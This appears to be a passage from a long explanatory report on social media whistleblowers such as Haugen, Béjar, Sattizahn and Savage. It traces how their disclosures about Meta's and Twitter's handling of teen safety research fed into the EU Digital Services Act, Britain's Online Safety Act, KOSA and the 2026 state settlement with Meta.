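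The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Twitter had laid off most of the team that reviewed tweets for abuse and inaccuracy. Figures that X later gave Australia's online safety regulator suggest that it cut only about 30 percent of its trust and safety staff worldwide, but 80 percent of its safety engineers. Losing the engineers may have mattered more in the long run, since Navaroli's team had already been counting users' strikes by hand for lack of better software.

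Musk also gave selected writers access to internal messages, which they published as the "Twitter Files". In December 2022 he posted an excerpt from Roth's doctoral thesis and suggested, falsely, that Roth wanted children to use adult services. In the passage, Roth argued that dating apps should consider the safety of teenagers already using them. Roth received threats and had to leave his home. Navaroli had told The Washington Post that speaking publicly exposed her and her family to "extreme risk".

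The FTC order was harder for Musk to undo. According to a letter FTC chair Lina Khan sent to Congress in 2024, he had told staff to give one of the writers unlimited access to Twitter's systems. Security employees refused because this could have exposed users' private data and broken the order, and they had colleagues look up material for the writers instead. X asked a federal judge to end or change the order, and the judge refused in November 2023.

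## Frances Haugen's documents and the laws that followed

Frances Haugen disclosed documents about Facebook a year before Navaroli and Zatko went public about Twitter. Legislators in Brussels and London were already working on social media laws, so they could use her evidence immediately. Her influence is easy to overstate, however, because much of what she asked for was in the drafts before she went public. Though not trust-and-safety staff by title, Haugen was lead product manager of Facebook's civic misinformation team, which looked at election interference around the world, according to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*.

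### How the documents got out

Facebook staff posted much of their research on an internal message board that colleagues in other departments could read. Before she left in May 2021, Haugen photographed thousands of pages on her screen. She was already in touch with the Wall Street Journal, which began its series on the documents that September.

Lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit, filed complaints for Haugen with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gave Congress redacted copies of the documents. Other news organisations obtained the redacted copies and published their own stories in October, known as the Facebook Papers. Haugen revealed her name in a television interview on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

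The SEC polices what companies tell investors and has no power over the design of an app, so Haugen's complaints, which cited research on teenagers, had to argue that Facebook had misled its shareholders. Reporting to the SEC had an advantage, though, because US law forbids employers to punish people who report suspected securities violations to it. No federal law gave similar protection to someone who reported that a legal product was bad for teenagers.

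### Evidence that Facebook had refused to share

Six months before the Journal's series, lawmakers at a congressional hearing asked Zuckerberg about children and mental health. He said that, according to the research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could have positive effects. In May 2021 Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, told reporters that its effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked for the company's own studies. Facebook sent a six-page letter that did not include them, and said it kept such research confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

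*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) compares these statements with the slides. Facebook's researchers had spent about 18 months on what they called a "teen mental health deep dive", and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited their work. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who worried about the same problem, visited the company's headquarters in January 2020. He told the reporters that nobody there suggested the company's own research had shown a problem.

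Because Haugen disclosed the documents themselves, Facebook had to explain slides that its own staff had written. If she had described the studies from memory, the company could have called her a former employee with a grievance, and outsiders would have had to choose whom to believe. On 29 September, at most seven weeks after telling the senators that such research was proprietary, Facebook gave Congress two of the presentations and published them with annotations. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, says in DW's *Facebook whistleblower to EU* (2021) that people like her had been saying for years that Facebook favoured polarising posts, but had no evidence to prove it before the disclosure.

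Blumenthal had another reason to value internal documents, having sued the tobacco industry as Connecticut's attorney general. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the transcript of a September 2025 hearing, he recalls that the industry's own papers won the case. The comparison with tobacco fits how Facebook had handled its research, but the evidence that smoking causes cancer was far stronger than anything in the Instagram slides.

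### What the teenagers told Facebook

The most famous slide, from 2019, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, gave the company's objections to how the Journal had used this and other findings.

| Finding in the Journal | Who answered | Facebook's objection |
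| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teen girls | About 150 respondents who had said they had such issues | 22 percent of these girls said it helped and 45.5 percent that it made no difference |
| Teenagers blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression | Focus groups of 40 users in the US and UK, all already struggling in some way | The same teenagers described its overall effect as positive |
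| Of teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the US traced them to Instagram | The teenagers who reported such thoughts, out of 1,309 surveyed in Britain and 1,296 in the US | They were about 1 percent of everyone surveyed |

The figure of 150 comes from Facebook's annotations, as reported by Michigan Public (2021). One third of 150 is about 50 girls. Even if Facebook had picked the 150 at random, the true share could easily have been from 25 to 40 percent. Facebook also hadn't designed the survey to represent the whole country. The 1 percent in the last row is about 26 teenagers.

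Raychoudhury was right that one in three girls with body image issues is very different from one in three of all girls. The Journal's article said the slide was about girls with these issues, but its headline didn't, and people soon left out that qualification. At the 2025 hearing, Blumenthal told the witnesses that Instagram made body image worse for "one in three girls".

She also pointed out that body image was the exception. On the other 11 issues in the survey, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. For sadness, 57 percent said it helped and 9 percent said it hurt, and for loneliness the figures were 51 and 13 percent. But in its notes on *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, Facebook warned that the method could not support claims about cause, because it recorded only what people believed about themselves. If so, this defence is weaker than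 it looks, because the answers can't show that Instagram relieves sadness any more than they can show that it harms body image.

In a much larger study in 2021, Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers with records of what they had seen on Instagram and for how long. Raychoudhury's reply doesn't mention this study. Facebook's researchers also thought some problems were specific to Instagram. They wrote that social comparison was worse there than on TikTok, which is about performance, or on Snapchat, where joke filters keep attention on the face.

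Outside researchers had mostly found little effect. The psychologist Candice Odgers, whose own peer-reviewed study had 2,100 participants, told Michigan Public that decades of research on young people and media had produced "mostly null" results. A small average effect can still include serious harm to a few people. Mosseri made a similar point to the Journal, saying that some of the problems might not be widespread but their impact on people could be huge.

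The slides are therefore better evidence of what Facebook's executives had heard from their staff than of what Instagram does to teenagers. That may be enough for a legislator, because a law requiring companies to look for risks and report them is easier to defend when a company is known to have found some and not disclosed them.

### The pause of Instagram Kids

Facebook was planning a version of Instagram for children aged 10 to 12, with parental supervision and no advertising. The plan was still going ahead when Mosseri spoke to the Journal for its September article. On 27 September, 13 days after the article appeared, Mosseri (2021) announced in *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental Supervision Tools* that the company had paused work on it.

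He wrote that Facebook still believed in the project and wanted time to consult parents, experts and regulators. He disagreed with the Journal's reporting but wrote that it had "raised a lot of questions". A Senate subcommittee was due to question Facebook's head of safety three days later.

Opposition to Instagram Kids predated the leak. According to EPIC's *Facebook Pauses Development of "Instagram Kids"* (2021), consumer groups and politicians had been asking Facebook to drop the product since reports of the plan came out in March. State attorneys general had objected too. Facebook had continued despite these objections for six months, so the articles and the Senate investigation that followed them are the best explanation for the timing. Haugen contributed to the pause, probably substantially, but her influence was not direct, because Mosseri mentioned the reporting without giving it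 as his reason.

Her documents also give reason to be cautious about the value of such announcements. Facebook had tested hiding like counts on posts, under the name Project Daisy, and told Zuckerberg in 2020 that it had seen no improvement in well-being. It still offered users the option in May 2021, after executives argued that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared.

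The parental tools that Mosseri promised for teenagers may have had a similar weakness. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, later told the Senate that in his surveys only about 2 to 10 percent of virtual reality users had adopted the company's parental controls. Meta did open another product to the same age group in 2023, when it lowered the minimum age for its virtual reality headsets from 13 to 10. Staff had called the plan Project Salsa.

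### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2020, nine months before the first article. Under the proposal, the strictest rules would require platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess their services' risks each year, take steps to reduce them, pay for an outside audit and give data to approved researchers.

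Haugen spoke to several of the people in charge of the law. *Facebook Hearing Strengthens Calls for Regulation in Europe*, a New York Times article archived by News Sniffer, quotes Thierry Breton, the commissioner leading the work, as saying that she "confirmed the importance and urgency" of the proposals. He also said there was now a strong will to finish them quickly. Věra Jourová, another commissioner, also used the word "confirmed". Christel Schaldemose, who was steering the law through the European Parliament, said Haugen had asked her to insist on regulating the platforms, and added, "And that is what I am working on." None of them said Haugen had changed their minds about what the law should contain.

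In November 2021, Haugen answered questions from five parliamentary committees for two and a half hours. Readers can compare what she asked for with the legislative text from before and after the hearing.

| What Haugen wanted | Proposal, December 2020 | Final law, October 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessments that go beyond illegal content | Included, but tied harm to minors and public health mainly to deliberate manipulation of the service | Removed that condition and added harm to physical and mental well-being |
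| Data for outside researchers | Only for researchers at academic institutions | Added other research organisations, and gave some nonprofit groups access to public data |
| Auditors who don't depend on the platform for work | The platform pays an independent auditor | The platform still pays, with new limits on its other business with the auditor |
| No loophole for trade secrets | A platform could object to a researcher's request on this ground | It still can |
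| No exemption for news media | None | None |

The new wording on risk is the change that most resembles Haugen's evidence. Facebook's slides described teenagers who felt worse after using an app that worked as intended, and under the proposal a company could have argued that this harm was outside its risk assessment. The slides plausibly helped bring about the change, since members of the Parliament raised teenagers' mental health with her at the hearing. But they were already discussing many amendments to the proposal, and neither Breton nor Schaldemose credited her with a particular clause.

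Haugen had less success on auditors. Rogal (2021), in *EU's Digital Services Act has potential to be a global gold standard*, reports an exchange between her and Dita Charanzová, a Czech member of the European Parliament who had worked on its early recommendations. Charanzová said the draft would in effect force Facebook to rebuild a unit like the civic integrity team it had closed, but would leave Facebook itself to reduce the risks, and asked whether Haugen thought this was a good idea. Haugen replied that auditors paid by Facebook would want to be hired again and might not be thorough.

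Unlike the proposal, the law also bans using minors' personal data to target them with advertising. Haugen welcomed the ban when she returned to the Parliament in May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen calls on EU*. This idea wasn't hers either, since the Parliament had already called for tighter limits on targeted advertising in October 2020.

Negotiators agreed on the DSA in April 2022, which is quick for an EU law of this size. The Commission had proposed the Digital Markets Act on the same day as the DSA, and negotiators finished it a month earlier, even though it deals with competition and Haugen's documents had little to do with it. Breton may well have been right that she strengthened the will to act, but the timetable would probably have been much the same without her.

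Haugen contributed to the DSA, but her influence on its text was modest. She may have had more influence by making the strict parts harder to remove. Facebook said it wanted regulation while opposing key parts of the rules on transparency and risk assessment, and its lobbyists had a harder job once members of the European Parliament had seen the company's own risk research. How much the law achieves depends on enforcement, as Haugen kept saying. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making it too hard for researchers to obtain public data.

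### Britain's Online Safety Act

The British government published a draft of its own law in May 2021. The draft named Ofcom, the communications regulator, to oversee online services. Companies would have to assess the risks to children, including those from their algorithms, and could face large fines. The joint parliamentary committee that examined the draft heard from Haugen on 25 October, a week after it heard from Sophie Zhang.

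Its chairman, Damian Collins, had told the New York Times that month that people had been talking about regulation for years and that Facebook's "wall of secrecy" was starting to fall down. The committee's December report cited Haugen repeatedly. It argued that the law should cover the design of services as well as individual posts, and that each company should name a senior "safety controller", who could be prosecuted if the company repeatedly failed to protect users. Haugen had made both points. In Brussels, two weeks after testifying to the committee, she said that individuals, not committees, should answer for a company's decisions.

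The bill then spent almost two more years in Parliament, under several prime ministers. These are the main results for the subjects she had raised:

- The Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, says at the start that services should be safe by design. The House of Lords added this statement in the last months of debate.
- The Act has no safety controller, but managers can face prosecution in some cases if their company defies Ofcom on child safety. Conservative backbenchers forced the government to accept this in January 2023.
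- Ministers dropped the duties concerning legal posts that might harm adults, after objections about free speech.
- Researchers got no right to platforms' data. The Act told Ofcom to write a report on the subject, and Parliament created a power to require access only in 2025.

By the time of the final votes, MPs also had in mind the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. In September 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Her father and other bereaved parents campaigned for the child-safety clauses until the end. Haugen's evidence clearly contributed to the committee's recommendations, but its link to the Act itself is much weaker, since other people secured the clauses closest to her views more than a year later.

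### The Kids Online Safety Act

American legislators had no bill drafted when Haugen came forward. Blumenthal and Blackburn, the senators whose request Facebook had refused in August 2021, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, four months after she testified to their subcommittee. At the 2025 hearing, Blumenthal described her revelations and then those of Arturo Béjar, another former Facebook employee, and called the bill a solution to "this problem". Béjar didn't testify until late 2023, so of the two only Haugen could have influenced the first version.

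The bill's main provision is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against specific harms. The Senate's list includes eating disorders, depression and anxiety, all of which Facebook's researchers had asked teenagers about. The evidence for Haugen's influence is stronger here than for either European law, because one of the bill's authors links it to her and it covers the same harms as the slides. Her influence still counts as contributory, since the two senators were already investigating the subject before the leak and parents who had lost children lobbied for the bill year after year. When it cleared a committee in August 2026, the sponsors' statement, Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn &amp; Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety* (2026), called this a victory for those families.

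The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on that version. Blumenthal said Meta had spent millions to stop the bill in the House. Civil liberties groups objected on principle, arguing that the government would indirectly be regulating speech. A company that can be sued because a teenager became depressed may remove lawful posts about depression to be safe.

On 29 June 2026 the House passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), it would require new parental controls and "reasonable policies" against harms such as violent threats, sexual exploitation and drug sales, but it leaves out the duty of care. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the bill set a minimum and that states could still pass stricter laws. Blackburn and Blumenthal opposed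 it, as did free-speech groups, for other reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expected companies to start checking everyone's age, because they would have to work out which users were teenagers.

KOSA advanced again on 5 August, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*). The bill kept the duty of care (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Blackburn said 75 senators now supported it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*). Almost five years after Haugen's testimony, it still needed a vote of the full Senate and an agreement with the House.

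### The complaints to the SEC

The SEC has not announced a case against Meta based on Haugen's complaints. It may have investigated and decided not to act, but it keeps tips confidential and rarely explains why it has closed an inquiry.

Such a case would have been hard to win. The SEC would have had to show that Facebook had misled investors about something that mattered to them. Facebook could have answered that its studies were small, preliminary and never meant to measure cause and effect. Those caveats carried little weight with the public but would have mattered a good deal in court. The complaints may have done more to protect Haugen legally than to change the company.

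### What happened to research inside Meta

Haugen found so many studies because Facebook's staff could then read one another's research. In *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*, Silberling (2025) reports that, according to a group of current and former employees, the company changed its policy on research into sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, six weeks after the leak. The group grew to six researchers, who made a formal disclosure to Congress, the SEC and the FTC, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025).

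Two of them testified in September 2025. Sattizahn had led research on safety in virtual reality, and Meta fired him in 2024. Cayce Savage, who had led Meta's research on young people in virtual reality, left in 2023. Neither had a trust-and-safety title, but both did safety research.

They described controls at every stage of a study. Before it began, lawyers could rule out a topic, method or question. During it, they might watch the interviews and tell researchers to erase what they had heard. Afterwards, they reviewed the report and decided who could see it. Jason Sattizahn says in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, that lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures. Researchers also learned to avoid words such as "illegal", and to include lawyers in their messages so that the company could claim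 legal privilege over them.

During a study in Germany, Sattizahn's team heard that adults had approached a child under 13 for sex acts on Meta's headsets, and Meta told the team to erase the evidence. Meta replied that privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn answered that the team had interviewed the child's mother, with her consent, and had recorded nothing that could identify the child. If that is right, the law Meta cited didn't require the deletion.

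Savage described a project to estimate how many headset users were underage. Meta's chief technology officer had approved it and a budget of more than $1 million, but someone then cancelled it without explanation. She believed that only Zuckerberg could have overruled him, and that an accurate count would have forced Meta to close many accounts. Both are her inferences, though she knew the project well because she had proposed it.

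Meta disputed most of this. Its spokeswoman said the allegations used a few examples to build a "predetermined and false narrative", a statement that Savage (2025) quotes and rejects in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. The company also said that its lawyers never edit results, that it had no blanket ban on research with young people, and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies, and that their complaint was about what lawyers had done to the research.

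The number of studies doesn't settle that question. Some research clearly survived. A survey that Sattizahn launched in January 2023 found that almost half of headset users had experienced harm, and one in ten had experienced severe harm such as racism or sexual misconduct. Meta also had a fair reason to want more careful reports, since Raychoudhury had complained that the leaked slides had blunt headlines and few caveats. Asking a researcher to add the sample size addresses that problem. It is much harder to see how the same concern could justify removing every survey question about emotional or psychological well-being. Sattizahn says a lawyer told him to do this, and that the lawyer agreed it was ridiculous but said they had to.

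The link between the restrictions and Haugen is fairly strong. Savage said managers told researchers the restrictions were meant to protect them from being part of future leaks. But Meta was also facing more investigations and lawsuits in these years, and lawyers for any company in that position would have wanted to know what its staff were writing down. The effects of the leak and the lawsuits are hard to separate because some of the lawsuits drew on the leak.

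Whatever the cause, the restrictions made it harder for staff to change Meta from inside. Sattizahn said he could no longer share findings with colleagues on other products who needed them. Staff who proposed safety features had less evidence to support them, and any documents leaked later might contain less information.

Outside research could make up for some of this, but Sattizahn thought only a government mandate would produce independent studies. In January 2024, two days before Zuckerberg testified to the Senate, Meta announced a voluntary programme to share Instagram data with researchers studying well-being, through the nonprofit Center for Open Science. The data would not include the posts people had seen, and Meta kept the right to review each request.

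Savage took a long time to decide whether to come forward. She told the senators she was worried about what her testimony might do to her former colleagues and to user research at Meta.

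## Arturo Béjar's evidence and the child-safety cases against Meta

Two years before Savage and Sattizahn testified, Arturo Béjar gave senators earlier Meta findings about what teenagers said had happened to them on Instagram. He had led an engineering group at Facebook and later returned as a consultant. After his Senate testimony, he helped test Instagram from outside the company and testified against Meta in court. In August 2026, a week after he testified at a trial in California, Meta agreed to limits on teenagers' use of its apps that went well beyond any its staff had got it to adopt.

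### Two spells inside the company

Béjar worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, largely on cyberbullying, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*. CWLA's *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Social Media* lists him as director of engineering for "Protection and Care", a title that suggests trust-and-safety work.

One problem for his group was that bullied teenagers rarely told Facebook. By 2012 the company understood that the word "report" put them off, often because they worried about getting themselves or the other person in trouble. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), for which Béjar did some of the research, adds that most teenagers gave up on a report if its wording didn't match their experience. Facebook rewrote its reporting tools in plainer language.

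Béjar's daughter later joined Instagram at 14 and received unwanted sexual advances from strangers. This was one reason he came back in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. He told the Senate that by then the company had removed most of the tools his group had built for teenagers, so the change he had won as an employee lasted only a few years.

### Asking users what had happened to them

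Meta's usual public measure of harm is prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram was 0.05 to 0.06 percent in the third quarter of 2021. This measure misses anything that hurts people without breaking a rule. When Facebook reviewed posts and comments that users had reported as bullying, more than 90 percent broke none of its policies. In half of the most severe cases, the material looked harmless or even friendly to a reviewer who didn't know the people involved.

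In 2021 Instagram staff tried a different approach, a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF. About 238,000 users answered. It asked whether particular things had happened to them on Instagram in the previous seven days, and it left them to decide what counted as bullying or an unwanted advance. These were some of the answers from users aged 13 to 15:

| Experience in the previous seven days | Share of users aged 13–15 |
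| --- | --- |
| Saw hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity | 26 percent |
| Felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts | 21 percent |
| Saw nudity they did not want to see | 19 percent |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13 percent |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8 percent |

Among users of all ages, 28 percent had seen bullying that week. This looks impossible to square with a prevalence of 0.05 percent, but the two measures count different things. Suppose 5 views in every 10,000 are of a bullying post, someone sees 700 posts a week, and the bullying is spread evenly. The chance of seeing at least one such post is then

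1 − 0.9995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

or about 30 percent. Both of Meta's numbers could therefore be right. The trouble is that a parent who reads only the first one will probably conclude that hardly anyone on Instagram sees bullying.

The survey had the usual weaknesses of self-reporting. People misremember dates and disagree about what counts as an unwanted advance, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Meta has pointed out that the figures came from what users reported, not from a review of posts, and has denied that its surveys conflict with its prevalence figures. Even if the survey had doubled the true rate of unwanted advances, more than 6 percent of the youngest teenagers would still have received them each week. The survey's sample was also far better than that of the study behind the famous slide on body image, which covered about 150 girls.

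### The email to executives

On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg, Mosseri, Cox and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. He described what had happened to his daughter and told them that 51 percent of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week. About 1 percent of those people reported it to Instagram, and about 2 percent of the reports led to any help, so about 200 in every million people with a bad experience got help.

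Béjar wanted Meta to set goals for reducing the bad experiences users described, in addition to its goals for removing posts that broke the rules. He also wanted teenagers to have an easy way to tell Instagram that someone had made an unwanted advance, whether or not the message broke a rule.

Sandberg replied sympathetically and Mosseri met him, but Zuckerberg didn't answer. On the day Béjar wrote to him, Zuckerberg said in a public post about Haugen's disclosures that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety. Béjar's consulting work ended that month. Nearly four years later, Fairplay still found no effective way for a teenager to tell Instagram about an unwanted advance.

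Béjar went public in November 2023, first in the Wall Street Journal and then at a Senate hearing chaired by Senator Blumenthal. "They knew, there are things they could do about it," he said of his former bosses, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Blumenthal's office published the documents Béjar had provided, and senators used his evidence to argue for the Kids Online Safety Act.

### Instagram's Teen Accounts

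In September 2024 Meta announced that it would move all teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings. The accounts are private, and adults can't message a teenager who doesn't follow them. Instagram filters offensive words and applies its tightest limit on sensitive posts. It shows teenagers a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes and mutes notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

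Meta said it wanted to reassure parents. Fairplay, which campaigns for children's safety online, thinks the company also wanted to reassure legislators, because the announcement came just before an important House session on the Kids Online Safety Act. Staff had asked for at least one of these defaults long before. According to a brief that plaintiffs suing Meta filed in 2025, researchers recommended making all teenagers' accounts private in 2019, and the growth team then estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year as a result. Meta said the brief relied on selective quotations. If the brief is accurate, staff waited about five years for Meta to make this change in full, and it did so when Congress was close to acting.

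Béjar tested the tools himself in March 2025. He repeated the work in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group whose co-director, Laura Edelson, is a computer scientist at Northeastern University. They started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements for Instagram and found 47 features they could test. They set up accounts on iPhones for an invented teenager, a supervising parent, and adults or other teenagers with bad intentions. For each feature, they acted out a situation in which it should work and recorded the screen.

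A feature got a red rating if it no longer existed or if a user could get around it in under three minutes. Yellow meant it worked but had a serious limitation, such as being switched off by default. Green meant it worked as Meta described.

| Type of feature | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
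| Time spent, age checks and others | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

Some of the failures were basic. When one teen test account sent another a message calling the recipient a whore and telling her to kill herself, the filter for offensive words neither hid the message nor warned anyone. Instagram had blocked one hashtag linked to eating disorders, but if a user typed most of it, the search box suggested similar ones. When a test account first opened its messages, Instagram suggested turning on disappearing messages, and it displayed a shower of emojis when the tester agreed. Teenagers can't report these messages once they have vanished.

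In March, adults could message teenagers who didn't follow them, four years after Meta had said it was stopping this. Meta had fixed the problem by the summer, but Instagram still recommended adult strangers for teenagers to follow, and once a teenager followed one, that adult could message them.

Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them. It said teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be right, because a filter that a teenager can bypass in three minutes may still protect those who don't try to bypass it. The researchers also rated features Meta had dropped the same as features that failed, and gave a minor reminder as much weight as the rule on messages from adults. They acknowledged that their method couldn't show how often teenagers came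 to harm. Meta could have answered that question with its own data, but it published no figures with its reply.

A later test of four platforms, described by the Social Science Research Council, rated 51 of 86 child-safety features broken, missing or too hard to find, so Instagram's results look fairly typical of the industry.

### New Mexico and Los Angeles

State attorneys general could do more with Béjar's evidence than Congress had. In November 2021 a group of them began investigating Instagram's effects on young people, citing press reports about Meta's own research. The investigation led a large group of states to sue Meta in federal court on 24 October 2023, two weeks before Béjar testified to the Senate. The states accused Meta of designing features that made children use its apps compulsively, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without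 their parents' consent. As evidence that Meta had deceived the public, their complaint compared the BEEF results with the much lower figures the company had published.

New Mexico sued separately that December and relied heavily on undercover evidence that didn't depend on any Meta employee. Its investigators opened accounts in the names of invented children and recorded the sexual messages and material the accounts received. Béjar also testified at the trial, telling jurors that Instagram was very good at connecting people with their interests, even when the interest was "little girls".

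On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million, equivalent to 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each. Good Morning America (2026) compared the penalties with Meta's market value of around $1.5 trillion. For a company of that size, the second phase, which began on 4 May, was potentially more important because the state was asking a judge to order product changes. It wanted effective age checks, the removal of predators, and protection for minors from encrypted messages that hide abusers. That phase ended in August with an order for $567 million and product changes, including limits on Meta's chatbots.

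The day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her mental health as a child. It awarded her $6 million, 70 percent of it from Meta. The award was tiny for a company of Meta's size, but thousands of other people and school districts had filed similar claims. The verdict didn't require Meta to change anything.

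### The settlement with the states

The multistate case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Béjar, a central witness in the first days, said that Zuckerberg's 2021 denial was "not an accurate statement", and that the culture Zuckerberg had created made it practically impossible to launch well-being and safety features. Mosseri began his testimony late on 25 August, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The parties announced a settlement the next day, and the judge signed the consent judgment within hours, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

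The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not Florida, New Mexico or Texas. Most of the product changes make existing features of Teen Accounts harder to ignore, and some become stricter if Meta's rivals accept similar terms.

| | Teen Accounts, 2024 | Consent judgment | If rivals join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily use | A reminder after 60 minutes | A block after two hours on Facebook and Instagram together | A block after one hour on each app |
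| Night | Notifications muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Apps blocked from midnight to 6 a.m.; notifications off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Apps blocked from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Who can lift the limits | A parent, for users under 16 | A parent, for all users under 18 | The same |

Under the stricter daily limit, a teenager who uses only Instagram would go from two hours to one, but a teenager who splits their time equally between Instagram and Facebook could still spend two hours a day on them.

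California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the other main terms:

- Meta must block notifications to teenagers from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. during the school year.
- It must stop showing them the number of likes and reactions on posts, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- It must offer them a feed that an algorithm hasn't personalised.
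- It must use stronger age checks to identify users under 18 and remove children under 13.
- It must improve the tool for reporting harmful content and respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports within six hours.
- It must not make false or misleading statements about its safety features.
- It must give an independent auditor broad access to information, and the auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

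In 2025 Béjar could use tests to show that Meta was advertising tools that didn't work, but the company could simply disagree. Now that a court order bans Meta from making misleading statements, the same finding from tests like his could be evidence that Meta had broken the order.

### How much Meta will pay

Reported totals range from $17 billion to $18 billion, mostly because Texas settled separately. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion and the Texas one at more than $1 billion. PPC Land gives a maximum of $17.2 billion for the main agreement.

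Meta doesn't have to pay all of this. It has guaranteed 70 percent, or roughly $12.7 billion over a decade, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Meta says another $5.3 billion depends on its rivals, Scientific American reports. The two figures total $18 billion, so they probably include Texas. At 70 percent, the guaranteed part of the main agreement would be about $12 billion.

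The rivals would have to accept a one-hour limit, a block at night and age checks, and make comparable payments to the states. The Star lists the rivals as Snap, TikTok and YouTube, while Meta names only TikTok and YouTube. Meta (2026) publicly called on those two to join, although it would owe billions more if they did. It has an obvious reason to want them to join, because a teenager whom Instagram blocks after two hours can open TikTok, and Meta could lose that user for good.

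The guaranteed payments average less than $1.3 billion a year, under 1 percent of Meta's 2024 sales. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), a court filing by both sides, Meta disputed the states' claims and asserted that its actions had always been reasonable and lawful. The states released their claims in return for the payments and product changes.

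### What staff had asked for and what the states got

| Proposal from current or former staff | Closest term in the settlement |
| --- | --- |
| Switch safety settings on by default (Béjar) | Time limits and night blocks apply unless a parent lifts them |
| Have outsiders test the safety tools (Béjar) | An independent auditor |
| Make it easy to report an unwanted advance (Béjar) | A better tool for reporting harmful content, with a deadline for replies |
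| Publish how often teenagers have bad experiences (Béjar) | A research foundation to study teenagers' well-being |
| Ban cosmetic surgery filters (design and well-being staff) | A ban for users under 18 |
| Hide like counts (Instagram staff) | Hidden for users under 18 |

The settlement's terms on default settings are close to what Béjar wanted. In court he said that optional tools such as Instagram's "quiet mode" were "designed to fail", and compared them to an air bag that drivers had to turn on before every trip. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that the settlement relies too much on parents, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Her criticism fits the new supervision tools better than the time limits. Very few of the headset users in Sattizahn's surveys had adopted Meta's parental controls, whereas the time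 limits stay in place if a parent does nothing.

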